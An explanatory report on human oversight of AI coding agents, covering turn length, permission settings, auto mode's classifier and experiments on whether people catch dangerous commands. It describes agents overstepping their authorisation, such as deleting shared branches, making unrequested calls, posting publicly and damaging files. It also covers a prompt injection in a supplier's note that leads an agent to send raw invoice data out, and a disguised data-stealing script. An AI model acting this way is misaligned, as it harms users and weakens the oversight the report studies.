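# How human oversight changes when AI agents turn many approved steps into one run

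## What is a human checkpoint, and what is lost when many turns become one run?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a file editor. A chatbot asked about a broken program replies with advice, while an agent opens the program's files, changes them and runs the result. Human oversight of agents means watching, approving, correcting or stopping that work. Much of it used to happen when the agent stopped and waited for a reply.

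According to its developer documentation, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works in a loop. The user types a request, and the software sends it to a language model with a list of available tools. The model responds with plain text, a request for a tool call, or both. A tool call is one action through a tool, such as running a command or clicking a button. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model's output contains no tool call. The loop doesn't need a person to continue, so a human gets a say only when the model stops with a question or a report, the software holds a call until someone allows it, or the user interrupts.

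A turn is the stretch of agent work between one human input and the next. A run is all the work an agent does on a task, from the instruction to the reported result, so a run may contain one turn or many. A checkpoint is any point in a run at which a person can see the work and change its course, and an approval gate is a checkpoint at which the agent cannot go on until someone or something says yes. A permission prompt is an approval gate that asks the user to allow a single tool call; auto-approve is a setting under which tool calls go ahead without one. (Anthropic's manuals use two of these words differently. In the developer documentation a "turn" is one pass through the loop, and in Anthropic's user guide a "checkpoint" is a saved copy of files that the user can restore.)

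### One task, done twice

Suppose a developer who maintains a small online shop wants an agent to do three tasks: fix a failing automated test (a short program that checks the main code), update the payment library (outside code the shop depends on), and then deploy the changed shop, which means releasing it to customers. The first time, the agent stops after each task. The developer has switched on auto-approve for tool calls within a turn, so the agent waits for approval only at the end of each turn.

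| Turn | What the agent does and reports | Where the developer can step in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests. One fails: a discounted invoice comes out a cent too high | Say that the test is out of date and the code is right |
| 2 | Traces the cent to a rounding rule and proposes a change | Point out that the accounts team relies on that rule, and ask for another fix |
| 3 | Edits the code and reruns the tests, which all pass | Read the edit, undo it or ask for changes |
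| 4 | Finds two newer versions of the payment library: a minor one, and a major one that handles refunds differently | Choose the minor one |
| 5 | Installs the chosen version, adapts the shop's code, reruns the tests | Try a refund by hand, and refuse to deploy if it goes wrong |
| 6 | Deploys and reports that the shop is live | Order a return to the old version, after the fact |

The second time, the developer asks for all of it in one sentence and goes to lunch. The agent may make exactly the same tool calls, but the five human checkpoints between turns are gone.

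The developer still has some chances to step in. Before the run, they can choose the wording of the request and the permission settings. While the agent works, a Claude Code user can press Escape to cancel the current tool call, or type a correction that reaches the model once the calls in progress finish. The developer could therefore intervene at any moment, but the agent never waits for them to do so. They can also read the final report, but if the agent picked the major version at what used to be turn 4, customers may already be getting refunds under the new rules by then.

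Claude Code can restore the edited files, but its snapshots do not cover databases, outside services or deployments. The old version of the shop can usually be restored, but a refund is harder to recall. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agentic AI, calls the exchange "notification rather than control" if an agent has done something irreversible before it asks.

### Four jobs that came with every stop

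In the six-turn version, the agent stopped because it had finished what the last message asked for. The stop served four purposes, even though nobody had to design it as a safeguard.

It authorised the next action. Nothing reached the customers until the developer had replied to the report on turn 5.

The checkpoint let a person correct the agent while corrections were still easy. At the end of turn 2, the person can object to the rounding change in one sentence. After turn 5, the same objection may mean reworking code that the agent has since built on top of that change.

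The checkpoint at each turn kept the developer informed. By the time they had to decide whether to deploy, they had heard about the rounding rule and the two library versions, and so had a basis for saying yes or no. Someone who is asked the same question at the end of a long run, without having followed the work, has to reconstruct all that or take it on trust.

The checkpoint also limited how much could go wrong before someone looked. An agent does no damage while it waits, so at most one turn's work could go unreviewed.

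These jobs came together, but they are easy to separate, and products now replace them one at a time. A permission prompt lets the user authorise a command but shows little of the plan behind it. It is also a weak way to correct the model, which receives a rejection message after a refusal and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An activity log only provides information. A sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent's actions away from the outside world, limits damage even when nobody is watching. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has made the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model called a classifier reviews most actions in the user's place. The classifier takes over much of the authorising and some of the limiting, but it does not leave the user any better informed about the work.

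### Oversight before, during and after a run

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, divide a run into specification, action and inspection. They map onto these phases the human-factors researcher Thomas Sheridan's list of what people do when they supervise automated machinery. The supervisor plans the task and teaches it to the machine before the run, monitors and intervenes during it, and learns from the outcome afterward.

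Baum and colleagues argue that people cannot rely much on the middle phase, overseeing the agent while it is working, once agents work at length. Checking every action defeats the purpose of delegating, and if the person looks only at patterns across many actions, some harms will be complete before any pattern is visible. They therefore move most of the effort to before and after the run. Beforehand, the person writes down rules, limits and the conditions under which the agent must call for help. Afterwards, the person inspects what happened and revises the rules for next time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also starts from the problem that people cannot approve each action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, according to risk and reversibility.

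Oversight in advance depends on foresight. The developer in the example did not know, before the work began, that a major version of the library would change refunds. A standing rule such as "ask before any major update" would have caught the change, if the developer had thought to write one. At a turn boundary, the developer didn't need foresight because the question came up together with the facts. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can rely on an employee's training, and on conversation, to convey reasons that nobody spelled out, whereas someone has to make those reasons explicit for an agent ahead of time.

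For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Before a run, the developers set standing instructions and limits, and worked out plans jointly with the agent. The form of oversight they discussed most was reviewing the finished work. They rarely monitored the agent during a run, and most never looked at its reasoning as it worked. When they did spot a problem midway, redirecting the agent could fail, and one participant had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

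This group is small, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so it is weak evidence of how common each habit is. Dhanorkar and colleagues explain the lack of monitoring by the way participants had split large tasks into small ones, so that each finished quickly and a glance was enough. In effect, these developers were making their own turn boundaries. This reason for not monitoring doesn't apply when an agent works for an hour on a task nobody has split up.

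### Five roles for the user

The role a product leaves for a person determines how many of the four jobs they keep. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes it from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and its developer can choose to build it that way.

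Their five levels are named after the user's role, and they illustrate all five with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document on demand. A *collaborator* edits the agent's draft plan, divides the tasks and can take over the agent's share at any time. A *consultant* lets the agent lead. The agent asks for preferences and expert knowledge, and the user can pause it and request changes but may be unable to take over the work. An *approver* sees the plan but isn't asked to comment on it, and the agent contacts them only when it is blocked, for example by a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

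The four jobs are not part of that scheme, but the controls that Feng and colleagues list for each role show which jobs survive.

| Role | Authorises the next action | Can correct the work | Stays informed | Limits damage before someone looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, each action | Yes, directly | Yes, by doing the planning | Yes, to about one action |
| Collaborator | Shares in planning and delegating; does not approve each action | Yes, by editing or taking over | Yes, through a shared view of progress | Partly; the agent also works alone |
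| Consultant | Reviews the plan | Yes, by asking for changes | Mostly, at each consultation | Up to the next consultation |
| Approver | Only flagged actions | Little beyond saying no | Little, unless the user goes looking | Only where a flag catches the danger |
| Observer | No | No; can only shut everything off | Only by reading the log | Only by shutting everything off in time |

The human's jobs do not shrink evenly from one row of the table to the next. The approver still has formal authority over the riskiest actions but has lost most of the running knowledge that made approval meaningful at the end of turn 5. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at this level. They also note that the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and may not do so reliably.

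Real products don't always fit neatly into one row. The developer at lunch is an approver if the deployment still has an approval gate. Without that gate, the developer is close to an observer, except that a user who is present can press Escape to redirect the agent, not just stop it. The scheme has still proved useful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, and traces such graded scales back to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed for undersea teleoperation.

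### Why watching is a poor substitute for stopping

Research on automation gives reasons to doubt that a person who no longer approves each step can oversee a run just by watching it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants and flight decks where machines handled routine control and people monitored them and took over in emergencies. Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge added that operators monitor poorly if the equipment has worked acceptably for a long time.

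Taking over is hard too, because skills decay without use and a good decision requires knowing what the process is doing right now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to find this out. An approver who answers a single question late in a run hasn't had that preparation. A deeper problem is that people must check a machine they installed because it decides better or faster than they do, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

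Experiments later measured part of this. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and the study tested whether they noticed the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constantly high or constantly low for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the missed malfunctions than those with alternating reliability.

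People can supervise reliable machines if monitoring is their only task. Under that condition, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This kind of complacency therefore seems to come largely from divided attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, reached the same conclusion, and added that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. People usually hand a long run to an agent so that they can do something else, which divides their attention in the way that made participants worse at detecting failures.

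Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this work to today's agents and reach a different conclusion from Baum and colleagues. They argue that checking outputs alone misses errors, so someone has to assess the work while the agent is running. Developers should therefore add deliberate points of friction and displays that help people regain their understanding of what is happening. They do not defend current permission prompts, which they say cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar prompts. The disagreement is about how effective better design can make oversight during a run. The laboratory results do not settle it, because monitoring gauges in a flight simulator is very different from reading pages of code and reasoning.

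A coding agent that has not yet touched anything outside its own files can usually stop and wait, losing little but time. Bainbridge's hardest cases, such as an aircraft in the air, were processes that nobody can simply switch off. In the six-turn version, the agent stopped five times and waited until someone read its work, so the developer did not have to watch it run.

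## How much agent work now runs without a human checkpoint?

The shop developer removed five stops by asking for everything in one sentence. Since late 2025, Anthropic has published several sets of figures on how long Claude Code works between human inputs and how users set its permissions. Most turns are still short, and half end within about 45 seconds. But by mid-2026 a large share of users had switched off at least some permission prompts, and in August Anthropic stopped making the prompts the default for most subscribers.

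### How long the agent works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions, from when Claude began working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months. Nearly every other percentile below the 99th was also stable.

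The growth was in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A turn that long is 60 times the median, so long turns must make up a larger share of the agent's working time than of its turns.

The longest turns grew steadily longer, with no jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models can't fully explain the increase, and that experienced users were probably coming to trust the tool and giving it bigger jobs. After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. Claude Code's user base had doubled between January and mid-February, and a change in who uses the tool can by itself shift a statistic about one turn in a thousand. Anthropic suspects that this influx contributed to the drop, and that people also came back from the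 holidays with more tightly defined work.

The length of a turn in minutes is also a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model does the same work in less time, and Anthropic offers a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast. An agent that splits a job among subagents (helper agents working in parallel) finishes sooner but does just as much work unsupervised. Turn length can also overstate autonomy, because Anthropic does not list permission prompts among the things that end a turn. A 45-minute turn may therefore include prompts that somebody answered.

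A count of actions doesn't depend on how fast the agent works. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) counted them in 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. On average, the longest unbroken chain of tool calls in a transcript grew from 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks also got harder, from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, so easier work doesn't explain the drop in messages.

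The trend among staff continued. According to Anthropic's February study, human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded. (The two series don't join up: for August 2025, one has 4.1 human messages per transcript and the other 5.4 interventions per session, so Anthropic must have counted differently.)

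Even among these employees, more than half of the 132 whom Anthropic surveyed in August 2025 said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. Some may have given a low figure because they took the phrase to mean work that needs no checking at all.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much wider group, with about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Combined with the February figures, four turns per session would mean that very roughly one session in 250 contains a turn of 45 minutes or more.

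A classifier also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The line between planning and execution is not always clear in advance. In the shop example, the rounding rule would probably have counted as an execution decision until someone mentioned that the accounts team relied on it.

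Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. It took about 12 actions per prompt for people the classifier rated as experts in the task, compared with five for novices, so user carelessness alone doesn't explain long chains. Experts may give instructions precise enough that the agent has less reason to stop.

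The turn-length data and the 400,000-session study both exclude non-interactive use, in which a script or another program starts the agent and nobody is in the conversation, so they miss the sessions with the fewest human checkpoints. Anthropic describes non-interactive use as a substantial share of activity.

In the February study, Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It compared its turn lengths with an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR had found that Claude Opus 4.5, a recent model at the time, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because METR measured how long tasks take people, in tests with no real consequences, while the turn lengths measure how long the agent runs in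 real work. The conclusion is also open to the objection that if an agent fails half of its five-hour tasks, its user has a good reason to check the work before five hours' worth has piled up.

### How many users have switched off the prompts

In the February data, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn on auto-approve.

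Anthropic interprets the gradual slope as a sign of accumulating trust, but some of it may reflect differences between heavy users and everyone else. The data covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been impatient with prompts from the start. They also interrupted the agent more often than newcomers did, so turning off the prompts did not always mean they had stopped monitoring it.

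*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an Anthropic product announcement from August, has later and more detailed information about the settings.

| Setting in Claude Code | What happens when the agent requests a shell command | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user answers a permission prompt | The default until August 2026 |
| Allow-rule | Commands that match the rule go ahead; others still need approval | 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for the shell by June 2026 |
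| Bypass permissions | The command goes ahead without a prompt | 25% of interactive sessions started in this mode in June 2026 |
| Auto mode | A classifier checks the command in the user's place | The default for new sessions on most subscriptions since 14 August 2026 |

An allow-rule is a line in a settings file. The shop developer might write a narrow one that covers only the command for running the tests, but many users had much broader rules. About 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which execute whatever code they receive. An agent that may run any Python script can use one to delete files or send data elsewhere, so Anthropic treats such a rule as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. If all these percentages are shares of active command-line users, as the wording suggests, then nearly everyone with a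 shell rule had one so broad that few actions would still trigger a prompt. Anthropic put the growth at roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

The same announcement says that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is weaker evidence than the 25% figure, which counts sessions, because a user who clicked once for a harmless command is included. The 25% figure misses sessions in which the user turned off the prompts later. It also can't be compared with the February auto-approve rates to show a trend, because those counted sessions without any manual approval and grouped them by the user's experience.

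### The change of default

Anthropic used these figures to argue that the prompts were already failing, partly because users who still saw prompts approved nearly all of them. On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team subscriptions, except for people who had pinned another default. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and for anyone using Claude Code through Anthropic's developer platform or a cloud provider, but Anthropic said it planned to make auto mode their default within about a month.

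On 22 October Anthropic announced that, from the following week, most Claude apps would start in auto mode for subscribers on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the same happened in their organisations. The change therefore extends auto mode to people who use Claude for work other than programming and who may never have opened a permissions file.

The effect of auto mode depends on how the user worked before. For someone who answered every prompt, it replaces human approval of most tool calls with an automated check. Users who switch from bypass mode gain a check they didn't have. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules while it is on, so a command that a "run any Python" rule previously allowed now goes to the classifier. The change could thus reduce the number of tool calls that a person approves but increase the total number checked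 by either a person or the classifier.

Some human checkpoints remain. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that real customers depend on). The deployment at the end of the shop example comes close to that description, but it will get this review only if the developer knows the advice and acts on it before going to lunch.

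OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar choice. In its Auto-review mode, an automated reviewer handles approval requests. It also has a Full Access mode, which Anthropic used as the counterpart to its own bypass mode when comparing the products.

### Agents that other companies build

Anthropic also sells access to its models through an API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic cannot reliably link the requests from such an agent into a whole run, so for the February study it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls at random and had Claude label each one from the surrounding context.

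About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this gap exists because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more independence.

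Having a human in the loop "in some way" does not mean that a person approved the call. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, the labels reporting no human involvement were nearly always right, but those reporting human involvement were sometimes wrong. For example, a message in the record might be text for the agent to moderate, written by someone with no part in steering the work. The 73% is therefore an upper bound on the human involvement visible in these records, and at least a quarter of the calls show none. A person may still have checked some of those agents' output later, in a customer's own system that Anthropic cannot see.

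Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That rate is reassuring for a single call but less so for a long run, since 100 calls at the average rate would include nearly one irreversible action. In practice, these actions surely cluster in certain kinds of work. In the shop example, most calls would read files or run tests, so the share of irreversible calls would be tiny even if the one deployment sent out the wrong refunds.

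Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Anthropic intends these scores only for comparing actions with one another. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk, which was among the higher scores, and 4.8 for autonomy. Anthropic often can't tell simulated actions from real ones, and many of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security tests. The sample gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of it.

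### Figures from OpenAI and Google

Almost all of these measurements come from one company studying the use of its own models, and none covers GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two other widely used coding tools. OpenAI and Google have released figures on their own staff, but they measured different things.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The company's best-known figure is the ratio of agent workdays to human research days. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warned against reading that ratio as a threefold gain in productivity, because it measures only how long the agents run. Running time is still quite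 informative about oversight. At that ratio, agents work nearly 25 hours for each eight-hour human workday, and a researcher who did nothing but watch one agent at a time could follow less than a third of that work.

OpenAI later estimated how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The increase means fewer tasks need a person to step in, which is one reason people might remove approval gates. But the rates don't measure how many gates remain, because an agent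 can succeed unaided while someone is watching or a gate is in place.

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers have to approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research and development but that humans remain involved. The 75% figure is consistent with that conclusion, because an agent can write most of the lines in a change that a person has directed. If nobody has directed the change, an engineer's approval at the end may be the only human checkpoint.

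Approval of that kind usually takes place in a separate code-review system, so statistics from inside an agent product don't include it. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses Claude Code's auto mode to run research agents overnight. Anthropic reports that by morning the agents have produced finished pull requests, which are proposed code changes that engineers review before merging them into the main code. Measured by prompts and interventions, such a run can have no human checkpoint after the first instruction, even though an engineer reviews the whole night's work at the end.

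## Did approving every action catch the dangerous ones?

When Anthropic stopped making permission prompts the default, it argued partly that users approved nearly all of them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, reported an approval rate of 93%, and the August announcement reported 97%. Vidmar (2026) noted in *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why* that neither post explains what the other is counting. The two figures may cover different prompts, so the increase may not mean that users became less careful over those five months.

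A high approval rate is weak evidence of whether users catch dangerous actions, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. If 2 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of prompts, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. At a 97% approval rate, users refuse about 30 prompts in 1,000. Those 30 might include both of the dangerous ones or neither, since people also refuse harmless commands when they want the work done another way. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they were not agreeing to everything. To find out whether approval works, someone has to show people dangerous commands and count how many they stop.

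### One planted command per tester

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so no dangerous command ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

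The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked it in 937, or 89%. The false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through, was about 86% for the testers and 11% for the classifier. Anthropic also reported how often only the tester or only the classifier objected, and the remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
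|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either the person or the classifier had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have caught 943. That is six more than the classifier alone, an improvement of about half a percentage point.

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous too, so a person checking after the classifier would catch fewer of them than the overall refusal rate of 13.6% suggests.

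The testers also refused a smaller share of the planted commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest sign of approval fatigue in the experiment. But some of the drop may come from differences between testers. People who approve quickly get through more prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to swap in the planted commands.

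Fatigue can't explain most of the misses anyway. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five dangerous commands out of six.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that the experiment was meant to support. The outside vendor did the recording, so bias is more likely to have come from the choice of commands. Anthropic chose commands it considered clearly dangerous, and it has not published them or reported how many different ones it used. If they resembled the cases its engineers had in mind when they built the classifier, the classifier's 89% catch rate is too high. That would exaggerate the gap between the classifier and people, but it would not make the human figure wrong. There is some reason to suspect this, because the classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in Anthropic's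 March evaluation, compared with 11% here.

Other features of the study probably lowered the human figure. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A tester could have noticed a destructive command and approved it anyway, thinking the environment was disposable. The study would count that as a miss. Someone working on a real project also knows things a newcomer doesn't, such as which folder holds the only copy of the customer records.

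It isn't clear how experienced the testers were. The announcement calls them "paid professional testers", but its chart caption, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his software blog, calls them "paid developers". If many of them did not program for a living, practising developers would presumably do better.

The figure may also be too high. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than many of the dangerous commands that come up in real use. Anthropic's March post describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local copies. A user skimming the approval prompt could easily think that was what they had asked for.

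Each tester saw only one planted command, so danger was rare in the experiment, as it is in ordinary work. But the experiment can't show whether the average arose because one tester in seven read every prompt or because every tester read about one prompt in seven. That difference matters to a company deciding whom to put in charge of approvals.

The announcement also omits the testers' false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts they refused. A tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command but been useless as a reviewer. Without that rate, the experiment compares people and the classifier only on how well they block dangerous actions, not on how well they allow harmless ones.

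Developers working on their own projects probably catch more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the classifier's result.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. It had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weak support, because people picked their own mode before the default changed, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

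No one seems to have published an independent repeat of the experiment. Willison, whose response was typical of the friendlier reactions, accepted that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11%. He also asked for outside confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files. He offered no new measurements of how well people review prompts.

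### When spotting danger is the whole task

Outside researchers have tested people's approvals in other ways, and their participants did much better. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed about a third of the threats.

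Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. In seven of its 18 actions, the assistant overreached, meaning that it went beyond what the user had authorised while pursuing the user's task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

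In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from an office assistant. Half of the requests were unsafe, and the 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe ones.

| Test | Reviewers | How common bad requests were | Bad requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
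| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 people outside software | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Wauters | Players in over 40,000 games | About 34% | About 66% | As high as 59% for one command |

The commands and the people differed, so the gap between 13.6% and the rest doesn't isolate the effect of any one factor. But in all three of the more favourable tests, bad requests came up constantly, and judging them was the participants' only task. Players of the game even knew that they were looking for threats. Anthropic's testers were trying to code, and the one dangerous prompt came among many ordinary ones. The flight-simulator experiments of the 1990s had already pointed to divided attention as a cause of such misses.

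Most people can recognise a blatantly destructive command when they look at it. Wauters' players stopped 88% of these commands, such as one that erases everything on the disk. Many of Anthropic's testers therefore probably approved commands they would have refused if they had read them. Everyday use of a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's set-up than to Wauters' game, because dangerous commands are rare and the user is focused on the task.

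Players who were hunting for threats also blocked safe commands. About 35% of them caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked a command that clears out old build files, a routine step before rebuilding a program, 45% of the time.

Yan's results also depend on what counts as a bad request. Of the participants who approved every action by hand, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many participants may have welcomed the phone call. Excluding the call, they blocked about 68% of the overreach.

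### What the prompt leaves out

Reading every prompt would not be enough to catch the dangerous actions, because the danger is often outside the prompt. The command that players in Wauters' game missed most was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script a project's settings file lists under "analyze". The history just above the prompt showed that script, which sent data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players approved the command. Players approved three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code.

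The same thing happens outside games. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that displayed a command but not its effect on the files. It gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but can run any code that someone has put in the script. Auto-approve contributed to more of the reports, 80, including some of those 31. These counts don't measure how risky either practice is, because they leave out the people who use it safely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, reports that most prompts in real products are a raw command on a single line, the least informative form it found.

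Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people do with more information. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing what went into the file several steps earlier.

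Each participant saw one of four prompts:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
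| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Linking the facts may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long to answer as with the conventional one. At those speeds, 100 prompts a day would take a person 55 minutes instead of 27. Someone who already clicks through one-line prompts may not read a longer one.

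The shop developer from the earlier example has a related problem. A prompt to install the new major version of the payment library looks like any other installation prompt. It would worry only someone who knows, or has just read, that the new version handles refunds differently. None of these experiments measured how often people catch an action because of private knowledge like this, though such knowledge ought to give a human reviewer the greatest advantage over a classifier.

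### Habits at work

Permission prompts could still catch dangerous actions if people skim most requests but slow down for the risky ones. Many developers say they do this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 of them answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

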